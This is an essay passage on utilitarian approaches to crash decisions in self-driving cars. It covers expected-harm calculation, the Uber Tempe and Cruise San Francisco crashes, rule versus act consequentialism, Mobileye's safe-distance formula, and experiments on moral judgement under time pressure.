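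Close to a tipping point, even a wrong choice adds little to the total expected harm. If the true probability is 0.26 and the car brakes because it has estimated 0.20, the expected harm is 0.247 instead of 0.240. A utilitarian can fairly call that a near tie. But swerving would have cut the cyclist's risk from 0.23 to 0.04 and exposed a motorist, who was in no danger, to a risk of 0.10. Sensor noise that hardly affects the total can therefore determine who gets hurt.

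Engineers would also struggle to check the estimate. They could not tell from a single emergency whether 20 percent was right, since the car either hits the cyclist or misses her. They would need records of about 230 comparable emergencies to distinguish a true rate of 20 percent from one of 25.3 percent with reasonable confidence.

Overlooking a person can do more damage than misjudging a probability. Suppose the software mistakes the oncoming car for an empty parked one. It leaves the motorist out of the sum, so the total for swerving falls from 0.24 to 0.14, and it steers towards the motorist.

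Injury estimates have a different weakness. They are averages over past crashes, and individuals differ in how vulnerable they are. In the same crash, a 70-year-old is about three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. Better sensors could tailor the estimates to individuals, but the resulting decisions might be unwelcome. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and can see that only one is wearing a helmet, it minimises harm by hitting the rider with the helmet, which penalises that rider for taking a precaution.

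Forecasts of movement depend on what the software takes each object to be. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that self-driving cars will probably use a model known as a partially observed Markov decision process. A car that uses this model does not settle on one description of the scene. It keeps a belief, which is a probability for every situation it might be in, and updates it after each action a and sensor reading o:

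b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

Here b(s) is the old probability of situation s, b′(s′) is the new probability of situation s′, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The software works out where each possible situation would have led, then gives more weight to the results that fit the new reading.

Suppose the software assigns a 60 percent probability that an object is a pedestrian crossing the road and a 40 percent probability that it is a bicycle travelling along the next lane. It then receives a new reading that is twice as likely if the object is a bicycle. The weights become 0.6 × 1 and 0.4 × 2, which rescale to 43 percent for the pedestrian and 57 percent for the bicycle. If a crossing pedestrian has an 80 percent chance of ending up in front of the car and a bicycle has only a 5 percent chance, the chance of a collision is about 37 percent. Software that used only the more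 likely label would estimate that chance at 5 percent and keep driving.

### Consequences that nobody can foresee

The Munich planner looks two seconds ahead. Suppose that hard braking in the cyclist example also has a 30 percent chance of causing a rear-end collision two and a half seconds later, with a harm of 0.1 to each of two people. That adds 0.06 and brings the true total for braking to 0.25, so swerving would be slightly better. The planner would leave out this added harm because the collision happens after its two-second limit.

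Engineers can make the machine forecast further ahead, but the forecasts become vaguer and require more computation. Utilitarianism sets no time limit, because it counts harm in a hundred years as much as harm now. James Lenman based an objection on this in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). In his best-known example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendant is Adolf Hitler.

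MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* break Lenman's argument into steps. Acts that affect who will later exist normally have enormous consequences that nobody can trace. Many of the most important acts are of this kind, and many trivial acts help bring them about. We can therefore foresee only a tiny part of the consequences. For example, a car that brakes may delay a couple on their way home, so that they conceive a different child, who has different descendants. If rightness depends on all of these consequences, Lenman argued, we have almost no idea which acts are right.

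The usual reply is that unknown effects cancel out in expectation. The difference in value between braking and swerving is

V(brake) − V(swerve) = N + F

where N is the part we can foresee and F is the part we cannot. For every story in which braking leads to a distant catastrophe, there is an equally likely one in which swerving does. The expected value of F is then zero, and N settles the matter. If someone offers you two sealed envelopes that might contain anything, and one has a £10 note clipped to the outside, you have a good reason to take that one, however much money may be inside the other.

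Lenman distrusted this reasoning because a lack of evidence about which outcome is likelier is not evidence that they are equally likely. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, defends it for what she calls simple cases, in which we have no reason to expect the distant effects to favour one act over the other. In complex cases, we have reasons pointing both ways and cannot tell how they balance, so the assumption that the effects cancel is much less plausible. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects her distinction and concludes that the problem is worse than she thinks.

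If the distinction does hold, one car's decision to brake looks like a simple case, unlike the rule for a whole fleet. Cars that always give way may encourage people to step into the road, and cars that would sacrifice their passengers may put off buyers, who then keep driving more dangerous cars themselves. These effects push in particular directions and repeat across millions of journeys, so we cannot treat them as noise that cancels out.

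*Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) replies to Lenman that, for statistical reasons, we can know that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences even when we cannot trace the results of a single act. A manufacturer can likewise compare two braking rules over many journeys, though only for the effects it records. Lenman's objection therefore does little to show that a car should ignore a foreseeable injury, and a car's failure to foresee the next five seconds is a more serious problem.

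### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software labelled her:

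| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
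| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors on the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 detected her in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its designers had not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

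The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. By the end of the delay, even the hardest braking the system allowed could not have prevented the collision. In that situation the design called for a warning sound and a gentle slowdown, and the car hit her at 63 kilometres an hour.

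The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to step in, but she had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors.

For most of those 5.6 seconds, more moral calculation would have changed nothing. A planner that predicts no collision calculates an expected harm of about zero for driving on, whether it adds up harms, applies maximin or follows a strict duty not to injure anyone.

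The last 1.2 seconds are different because the software was designed not to brake hard when it could not prevent a collision. A rule that minimises expected harm would rank a slower impact above a faster one. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. If it had reached its permitted braking force at once, it would have hit her at roughly 28 kilometres an hour. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and under that limit the speed would have been closer to 56. The rule would have helped, but almost any moral theory would also require braking, since the decision did not involve weighing one person against another.

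The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake, a simpler system, might have saved Herzberg, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of her movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The brake avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its revised software would have identified her and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. Both companies had an interest in the outcome, but both results point to perception and braking as the remedy.

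### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi, operated by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, ran over her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) assembles a timeline from reports that Cruise commissioned. The software's forecasts 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit the woman were consistent with a collision between her and the other car, but the software did not account for possible collisions between two other road users. The Munich and Eindhoven planners have the same gap because their sums include only collisions with the car they control.

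The other car struck her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. About a second later the taxi's software lost track of her, then recognised her only intermittently. She entered the taxi's lane 6.6 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. If the taxi had braked at that moment, it would have avoided her, but it sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 30 kilometres an hour.

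The engineers who analysed the crash for Cruise concluded that the taxi could not have predicted it, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Koopman replies that the software failed to recognise the warning signs. Even if the engineers are right about prediction, their analysis found that the taxi still had time to brake once the pedestrian was in the lane.

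The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after impact and began moving again a twentieth of a second later, dragging the woman about six metres at up to 12 kilometres an hour. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between pulling over and staying put based on characteristics of the collision, such as where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software misclassified this collision as a side impact, so it pulled over. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software never identified them.

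Comparing expected harms could have helped here. Suppose, using invented numbers, that waiting in the road carries an expected harm of 0.001, from traffic that might hit the stationary taxi, and that dragging a person adds a harm of 0.5. The taxi should then stay still if there is more than a 1 in 500 chance that somebody is under it. The software had braked because it assumed the object ahead might be a person. It would have kept the taxi still if it had included that possibility in the comparison, but with only the label "side impact" it would have made the same mistake as the existing routine.

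A fixed rule would have worked as well. Koopman recommends that after a collision a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff to look. In this case the staff connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already moving. Such a rule can leave cars blocking the street, and Koopman suspects that criticism of driverless taxis for doing this had encouraged Cruise to make them pull over quickly. But the rule does not require the software to estimate a probability in circumstances it has probably never encountered.

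### Do such dilemmas occur at all?

In both Tempe and San Francisco, the car should have braked sooner and did not have to choose between victims. Many engineers think nearly all real emergencies are like this. David Twohig, a former Waymo executive, made their case in an interview covered in Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026). He said that journalists and philosophers discuss the trolley problem but engineers do not, because they design the car never to get into such a situation or react too late.

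That is a sound design goal, but some cars may not meet it. Uber's and Cruise's cars reacted too late, even though their engineers did not intend them to.

In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued that a trolley case requires a car with too little control to avoid a collision but enough to choose whom it hits. That combination should be rare, since whatever prevents a car from avoiding a collision, such as ice or a very late warning, also tends to prevent it from choosing whom it hits. He thought ordinary situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with a limited view, deserved more attention.

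In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), Julian De Freitas and colleagues called these dilemmas too contrived to guide engineering or policy. They also doubted that a car could reliably recognise a real one. Suppose, for illustration, that one emergency in a million is a true dilemma, and that the software wrongly reports a dilemma in one emergency in 10,000. About 100 of every 101 reports will then be false. A car that swerves towards the smaller group in response to these reports will usually endanger people when it could have avoided everyone.

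Roff objects that trolley cases leave out the uncertainty and repeated planning of real driving. She adds that a car that learns from rewards would need to practice on hundreds or thousands of dilemmas, and someone would have to decide beforehand which answer to reward, because the mathematics cannot determine it. Her argument suggests that dilemmas describe driving poorly, but it does little to challenge adding up expected harms, since planners already recalculate expected harm in every cycle.

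Crash records offer only indirect evidence of how often dilemmas occur. When NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation of Cruise, its *ODI Resume* (2025) counted 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five ended in a collision, three of them with injuries, and in all five the car had tried and failed to avoid the person. The summary does not record whether any of these manoeuvres endangered somebody else, so it cannot be used to count dilemmas. NHTSA also depends on what companies tell it, and it took action against Cruise because two of the company's reports on the San Francisco crash had omitted that the car dragged a pedestrian.

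More recent trouble looks equally ordinary, since deciding to stop for a school bus requires no theory of aggregation. According to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*, by December 2025 Waymo's taxis had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, at least 19 times that school year. Five of those cases came after software updates meant to fix the problem.

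These records support the engineers' view that perception and basic rules deserve most of the effort. The rarity of true dilemmas is a weaker argument, since the point Bonnefon and colleagues made about millions of vehicles still applies. Cruise estimated that its pull-over fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so if all their cars had the same fault, it would cause 30,000 to 300,000 such collisions annually. True dilemmas may be far rarer than these collisions and still happen every year.

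Geoff Keeling's *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues that trolley cases would be useful even if they never happened. Philosophers use them to isolate a moral principle, much as a physicist uses a frictionless surface, and can then ask how it applies to the smaller risks of normal driving. This works only if the principle still holds for those risks. Someone may refuse to let a car kill one identified person to save two, yet accept a rule that shifts a tiny risk from many people to others.

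The engineer Noah Goodall has argued that cars already constantly make choices that shift risk from some people to others. His example is a car in the middle lane of a motorway, with a large lorry on its left and a small car on its right. The middle car can keep slightly to the right to make the worst collisions less likely. The occupants of the small car did not agree to this and get nothing from it. Suppose that each such pass raises their chance of a crash by one in a billion, and that a fleet makes ten billion passes a year. Without any of its cars facing a dilemma, the fleet will cause about ten extra crashes with small cars a year in exchange for fewer with lorries.

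## A standard for judging acts and a procedure for choosing them

An engineer chooses once how far a fleet of cars keeps from lorries, and the cars then apply that choice billions of times. The main utilitarian reply to the problem of time relies on the same division of labour. It treats utilitarianism as a standard of rightness, an account of what makes an act right or wrong whether or not anyone uses it to decide. Utilitarianism need not also be a decision procedure, the steps an agent goes through to choose. A car that brakes because of a stored rule has acted rightly if braking was the option with the least total harm, even though the car did not add up the harms.

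### Sailors and the almanac

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill answered critics who said that nobody has time to work out, before acting, how an act will affect the general happiness. Mill replied that people have had the whole past of the human species to learn which kinds of act do harm. He compared them to sailors, who depend on astronomy but go to sea with the Nautical Almanac, a book of precalculated tables for finding a ship's position. He thought that people could keep improving their moral rules, and that they should apply the principle of utility directly when two of those rules conflict.

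Henry Sidgwick separated the standard from the motive in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He argued that universal happiness can be the test of right conduct even if people produce more of it by aiming at something else. Bales (1971) gave the distinction its modern form in *Act-utilitarianism*. Critics had pointed to the difficulties and paradoxes of applying utilitarianism to particular situations, and Bales claimed that they had confused an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions.

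In the stock market, for example, the most profitable day to sell a share is the day its price peaks. That is the correct standard for judging the sale afterwards, but it doesn't help an investor choose a day. A car also needs a way to choose. Bales's distinction may protect utilitarianism from refutation, but it doesn't provide a decision procedure that a programmer could write.

Railton (1984) distinguished subjective consequentialism, on which an agent facing a choice should always try to work out which act would do the most good, from objective consequentialism, on which the right act is the one that in fact does the most good. Someone who holds the objective view can use whichever decision procedure has the best results, and which one does is a question of fact. One of Railton's examples is an emergency that leaves no time to deliberate. A person who wants to do the most good has reason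 to train herself to help at once. The habit will sometimes lead to mistakes that she would have caught by stopping to think, but she would do worse without it.

Railton added that the size of the gains and losses matters as well as how often the agent acts rightly. If two braking policies were tested on the same 1,000 emergencies, one might lead to 100 slightly worse choices, each adding 0.01 to expected harm, for a total of 1. The other might lead to only five worse choices, each adding 0.5, for a total of 2.5. The first policy is better, even though it leads to twenty times as many errors.

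### Hare's archangel and Hooker's code

Richard Hare described two levels of moral thinking in *Moral Thinking* (1981) and illustrated each with an imaginary character. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses. He can survey every consequence of every option at once, so he needs no rules. The prole cannot reason this way and relies on principles that are easy to remember and quick to apply. Hare thought everyone is partly like each. In his view, people should normally think at the intuitive level, where they act on simple principles. They need the critical level, where they reason like the archangel, to choose those principles, settle conflicts between them, and handle cases so unusual that the principles may not fit.

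David McNaughton objected in *Moral Vision* (1988) that people cannot divide their minds like this. Someone who believes that a rule against lying is only a useful device will not feel bound by it when a lie looks useful. Hare had already answered this kind of objection in his book by saying that he did his own moral thinking on two levels, so it must be possible. The difficulty does not arise for machines, because the engineers do the critical thinking and the car acts on the result. But conflicts between principles and highly unusual cases can arise in the middle of an emergency, when the engineers are not there.

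The philosopher Brad Hooker makes rules part of the standard itself. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Rule Consequentialism*, defines an act as wrong if it breaks the code of rules whose acceptance by the overwhelming majority of each new generation would have the greatest expected value. He suggests setting that majority at around 90 percent, so that the code still needs rules for dealing with people who reject it. The burden of teaching the code counts too. If a demanding code does 5 units more good than a simple one, but teaching it takes away 7 units instead of 1, the simple code is better.

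Railton and Hooker could support the same software but would judge some crashes differently. Suppose a car follows the best available rule, brakes in its lane and hits a cyclist it could have missed by swerving. Railton would say that the designers were right to install the rule but that the braking was wrong, because swerving would have had a better result. Hooker would say that the braking was not wrong if the rule belongs to the best code.

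### Choosing a policy in advance

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) that programming a car differs from standing at a trolley switch. The bystander at the switch decides alone and at once, considering only the few facts in the story. Many people decide how a car will behave in a crash, and they plan for a range of possible accidents and can take any relevant consideration into account. They also have to work with probabilities, whereas the bystander knows exactly who will die.

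These people have plenty of time. Six months is more than 400 million times as long as the 34 milliseconds that the system in *Beyond Planning* has left after perception. They can also add up something that a car in an emergency cannot. For a policy π, the total harm in a year is

T(π) = Σₛ f(s, π) × h(s, π)

where f is how often situation s arises when the fleet follows the policy, and h is the expected harm of what the policy makes a car do there. A planner in an emergency compares only values of h, for a situation it is already in. A designer can also reduce f, so that fewer emergencies happen.

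Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, published a policy of this kind in 2017. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua turned some common-sense driving rules into formulas. The best known gives the smallest safe gap behind another car:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car's maximum acceleration before it responds is a, the minimum braking it will then apply is b, and the front car's maximum braking is B. If both cars are travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, ρ is half a second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be at least 23 metres. If it is smaller, the rear car brakes until the gap is safe again.

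At the moment of danger, the car checks one inequality without estimating how badly anyone would be hurt. But somebody had to weigh harms and benefits beforehand to choose the numbers in it. For example, raising b from 4 to 6 shrinks the safe gap to about 14 metres. More cars then fit on the road, but the rule relies on harder braking, which may be impossible on a wet surface.

Such a rule might also work better in a world where everyone followed it than in real traffic. A human driver may pull into a 23-metre gap, and the car behind must then drop back again. Similarly, Railton rejected rule consequentialism because the ideal rules could have terrible results when other people do not follow them. Hooker (2026) considers excessive idealisation among other objections in *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale*. Designers can avoid the problem by calculating T for the traffic their cars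 will actually meet.

### When pedestrians learn the policy

The frequencies in the formula also depend on what other people expect. Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to study this in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). A pedestrian who steps in front of a human driver takes the risk that the driver is drunk, distracted or stubborn. If she knows that a self-driving car will always stop, she has little to fear. Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians could behave with impunity and that the cars would move slowly through cities.

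The effect could reverse the ranking of two policies. A fleet can yield early, slowing down as soon as someone approaches the kerb, or it can yield late, slowing down only when someone is already stepping out. With invented numbers:

| Policy | Risk of injury each time someone steps out | Times people step out in a year | Injuries in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield early, before people learn | 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 10 |
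| Yield early, after people learn | 1 in 100,000 | 3 million | 30 |
| Yield late | 2 in 100,000 | 1 million | 20 |

Yielding early halves the risk in any single encounter, but once pedestrians adapt to this, it causes ten more injuries a year. A car that compared its options anew in each encounter would always yield early, because the pedestrian in front of it has already decided what to do.

A full utilitarian total would also include the minutes that pedestrians save by not waiting and the minutes that passengers lose, and the city might be better off with the slower cars. Whether yielding early backfires at all is an empirical question. People can learn a policy only if most cars follow it, which is relevant to whether everyone should have the same "ethics settings", a question Nyholm (2018) discusses in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*.

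### Following a rule that is plainly doing harm

J. J. C. Smart accepted rules of thumb as a way to save time. But in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), he objected to keeping a rule while knowing that breaking it would do more good in the case at hand. He called this rule worship. A car would show the same fault if a child fell off a bicycle in front of it and it stayed in its lane to avoid crossing a solid white line, even though the next lane was empty.

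Hooker replies that the best code includes a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, even if they have to break other rules. Mobileye's rules include a similar requirement that a car avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. But this does not require a car to scrape a parked van to save a pedestrian's life, even though anyone who compares the harms would easily choose to do so.

It is hard to say what counts as a disaster. Woollard (2022) reports in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* that Hooker accepts that the exception for disasters is vague but argues that this does not undermine his theory. Unlike a person, a program needs a definite test for when to break the normal rule.

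A utilitarian can derive a threshold from how often the software wrongly reports an exception. Suppose its reports of exceptions are as unreliable as the reports of dilemmas in the earlier example, where real cases were one in a million and only about 1 report in 101 was true. If breaking the rule prevents a harm of G when the report is true and causes a harm of L when it is false, breaking it pays only if

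(1/101) × G > (100/101) × L

or G > 100 × L. The car should therefore break the rule only when the possible gain is more than a hundred times the possible loss. Below that level, sticking to the rule is not worship, because the car does not know that the rule is doing harm.

The argument depends on weighing the right harms. Uber made its software wait a second before braking hard because of concern about false alarms. But an unnecessary emergency stop usually causes a jolt and sometimes a rear-end collision, whereas a second's delay can kill someone. Because the harm from delay can be so much greater, even a fairly unreliable alarm can justify braking.

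### Rules with too many exceptions

If a rule does harm in some situation, a utilitarian has reason to add an exception for that situation. David Lyons argued in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965) that this process has no natural end until the rule has an exception for every case in which breaking it would do more good. Rule utilitarianism then requires exactly the same acts as choosing case by case.

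Hooker answers that a code with endless exceptions would have bad effects if people accepted it. It would take too much time and effort to teach, it would tempt people to imagine that an exception applied whenever that suited them, and nobody could trust anyone else to keep to it. These are good points about people, but the first two are weaker for cars. A company can copy a million exceptions into every car for almost nothing, and the software is not tempted to favour itself, though the company that writes it may be.

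Collapse would not bring back the time problem, however, because a complete and correct table of stored answers would give designers the results of case-by-case choice at the speed of a rule. The number of possible situations limits such a table, since just 30 yes-or-no features produce more than a billion of them.

Designers also have reason to keep rules short so that people can trust and test them. A cyclist can learn how much room cars usually leave her, but a billion exceptions would be too many for her to learn or for a regulator to check. The pedestrian example shows a further limit to the collapse. If people respond to the fleet's general policy, one unexpected early stop will hardly change their habits, so each exception looks harmless. A designer who adds an exception for every such case ends up with the policy of always yielding early, with its 30 injuries.

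### Situations nobody planned for

Mill's almanac works because the stars are predictable, but Uber's designers had not planned for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, as Elaine Herzberg did. Hare would have called for critical thinking in a case that does not fit the rules, but a car may have a second or less to do it.

The usual remedy is a fallback that does not depend on understanding the situation. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* makes the ambitious claim that, because of how vehicles behave physically, a car's best emergency stop is the optimal response to every trolley dilemma on real roads. If that is right, a car does not need to calculate a sum or consult a list of exceptions in an emergency.

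The physics supports the more limited claim that stopping is a sensible default in a town centre. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared from 30 kilometres an hour stops in about 5 metres, while moving two metres sideways at the same rate of acceleration would take more than 6 metres of road. At 108 kilometres an hour, stopping takes about 64 metres and moving sideways only about 23. These figures assume that the tyres reach full grip at once. On a motorway with an empty lane alongside, steering may therefore avoid a crash that braking cannot. Standing still is not always safe either, for instance on a railway crossing.

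Replacing the rules with a sum would not solve this problem, because a planner can count only the people it detects and the outcomes its model includes. After a crash, engineers can correct either system, much as Mill expected people to correct their moral rules. They may need several attempts, as Waymo did with school buses in Austin, and people remain at risk in the meantime.

### Rules with hidden reasons

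Disturbingly, a plain comparison of injury totals from the pedestrian figures favours deceiving the public. A company could announce that its cars yield late and secretly make them yield early. If people believed the announcement, they would step out a million times a year at the lower risk, and only ten would be hurt. Either honest policy would lead to at least twice as many injuries.

Sidgwick accepted that utilitarians might sometimes have to conceal what they were doing, and added that they should keep this opinion fairly quiet too. In their introduction to *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (1982), Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because it has a small elite work out what is best while everyone else obeys rules without knowing the real reasons for them. Williams also thought a theory has a serious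 problem if it requires people not to use it when making decisions in important areas of life.

Railton replied by imagining a demon who punishes humanity whenever people fail to think like followers of Kant. Consequentialists would then have good reason to stop thinking like consequentialists, but that reason would still come from their own standard. Railton also rejected the demand that a true moral theory must always be fit to announce in public, because this demand exempts the act of spreading a theory from judgement by its consequences.

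This is a good defence of utilitarianism as a standard, but it gives pedestrians little protection. A utilitarian can object that the bluff would soon fail, since people would see the cars slow down every day, and that a company caught lying about safety would lose public trust. This objection makes the wrongness of the lie depend on the chance of discovery. Hooker has a firmer answer, because rule consequentialists generally hold that a moral code must be suitable for everyone to know. The company would then have to choose between the honest policies and accept at least 20 injuries.

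### Would a faster machine need rules?

Faster machines may still need rules, because people have reasons to follow them other than slow thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four reasons for not calculating case by case. Agents often lack information about the consequences, getting it can take more effort than it is worth, they make mistakes when they are biased or in a hurry, and other people may stop trusting agents who will break any promise to produce more total good. Extra speed mainly helps with hurry. It may also reduce the effort of processing information, but it does not let a machine detect what is behind a parked van.

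Accuracy makes more difference. If the software from the earlier example falsely reported an exception only once in a million emergencies, about half of its reports would be true. The car could then break its normal rule whenever the possible gain exceeded the possible loss, instead of only when the gain was a hundred times the loss. Speed improves rules too. Cutting the response time from 0.5 seconds to 0.1 reduces the safe gap in the Mobileye example from 23 metres to 14, and the car still follows a simple formula.

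Even two archangels would need a way to coordinate. Suppose two identical cars meet at opposite ends of a bridge wide enough for only one. If both go, they crash, and if both wait, neither gets across. The best choice for each depends on what the other will do, so doubling the speed of both computers would not solve the problem. Philosophers disagree about how serious such problems are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Harsanyi among those who thought that trust would break down in a society of calculators, and Peter Singer and David Lewis among those who thought it would not. A calculating car would still have good reason to follow a priority rule if it expected the other car to follow it. It usually matters little whether the rule favours the car going uphill or the one coming from the north, as long as both cars use the same rule.

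## What people and language models choose with little time and with more

Mill and Hare thought that people who have no time to calculate should follow simple moral rules. The psychologist Joshua Greene has proposed that human minds already work roughly this way. In his dual-process theory, automatic emotional responses produce typical rule-based judgements, such as disapproving of killing one person to save several, while slower, controlled thinking produces typical utilitarian judgements. If he is right, people who must answer quickly will reject such killings more often than people who have time to think.

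### Mental load and time limits

Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2007), in *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, tested the theory by distracting people while they made moral judgments. The 82 participants read dilemmas in which someone could save several people only by personally killing one. Some of the time they also had to watch a stream of digits and press a key whenever a 5 appeared. This extra task slowed participants by about three quarters of a second when they gave the utilitarian answer, approving of the killing, but did not slow their refusals. They approved about as often with the task as without it.

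In *Time and moral judgment*, Suter and Hertwig (2011) limited how long people had to answer. Their 67 psychology students first read each dilemma, which took about 27 seconds. Half then had at most eight seconds to answer, and the other half had to wait three minutes before answering. In one dilemma, a crew member must throw a passenger out of an overcrowded lifeboat to keep it afloat. In cases like this, where the killing is the means of saving the others, the hurried students refused 52 percent of the time and the unhurried ones 31 percent. Time made no clear difference when the death was a side effect or when nobody had to touch the victim. A second experiment, which simply asked 80 students to answer quickly or to deliberate, gave almost the same result.

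Suter and Hertwig also distracted 34 people for three minutes and then asked for their gut reaction. These people also refused only 31 percent of the time, so the unhurried students may not have needed their three minutes to calculate anything.

Later results are mixed. Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, also found that people gave fewer utilitarian answers to difficult dilemmas when they had less time. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, found the opposite among 119 Japanese students. The share of utilitarian answers to the standard trolley case fell when the students deliberated and fell again, to 37 percent, after a group discussion.

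The largest of these experiments, reported in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016), tested 1,413 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Some were under time pressure and some under mental load, and neither had an overall effect on their choices.

| Experiment | People | Less time or attention | More time or attention | Utilitarian answers (less / more) |
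|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suter and Hertwig, killing as a means | 67 | 8 seconds at most | 3 minutes | 48% / 69% |
| Suter and Hertwig, killing as a means | 80 | Asked to be quick | Asked to deliberate | 50% / 68% |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | 119 | Intuition | Deliberation | 53% / 44% |
| Tinghög and colleagues, time | 1,102 | 35 seconds at most | 35 seconds at least | 49% / 45% |
| Tinghög and colleagues, mental load | 311 | Distracting tasks | Easy tasks | 46% / 51% |

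Tinghög and colleagues included the footbridge dilemma, where stopping the trolley means pushing a man onto the track. Among the hurried participants, 25 percent approved of pushing, compared with 15 percent of the others. Greene's theory predicts the opposite, that time pressure will make people less willing to push.

This experiment also has a weakness, because people who answered after 34 and 36 seconds could be in different groups despite having almost the same time to think. Tinghög and colleagues confirmed with a separate puzzle that time pressure makes people answer more intuitively, but that puzzle had limits of 7 and 20 seconds. Their null result is therefore good evidence that a few seconds more or less seldom matter, but weaker evidence about the effect of three minutes.

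Other experimenters have asked people for a snap answer and then for a considered one. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) describes a study in which about 74 percent of the pairs of answers were utilitarian both times, and about 11 percent went from non-utilitarian to utilitarian. Most people who ended up favouring the larger group had favoured it from the start.

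Quinlan and Cohen also doubt that the answers reveal how people reason. Someone who approves of pulling the lever may have added up lives, followed a rule about saving people or guessed. Five professional philosophers judged that fewer than half of the dilemmas in a widely used set involved a choice between a utilitarian option and a rule-based one. *The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale* reports a similar criticism from the philosopher Guy Kahane, who thinks that people solve these puzzles with common-sense morality rather than either theory.

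One experiment comes closer to testing whether people add up lives, because it varied the number at stake. Participants were more willing to kill one person to save 500 than to save five when under heavy mental load, but the larger number made no difference under light load. Quinlan and Cohen report that other researchers take these results to mean that load made people more willing to kill one person to save many, the opposite of what one would expect from Greene's theory.

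The evidence therefore supports only a narrow version of Greene's claim. When killing is the means of saving others, time pressure sometimes makes people refuse more often, mainly in small groups of students. The evidence does not support the general claim that people follow rules when they answer quickly and choose the best total outcome when they answer slowly.

### Decisions at the wheel

Because steering a car is different from reading about a trolley, some researchers have tested people in simulators. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber and colleagues, 2017), participants drove a virtual car towards obstacles in two lanes and chose which to hit. The obstacles included groups of different sizes and people of different ages. Participants generally tried to minimise total harm, even though they had to choose while driving.

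In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017), Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues used a similar set-up with objects, animals and people. Gordon Pipa, a member of the team, reports in a summary for the conference *ECEM 2017* that severe time pressure made choices less consistent. He takes this as an argument for leaving such decisions to algorithms.

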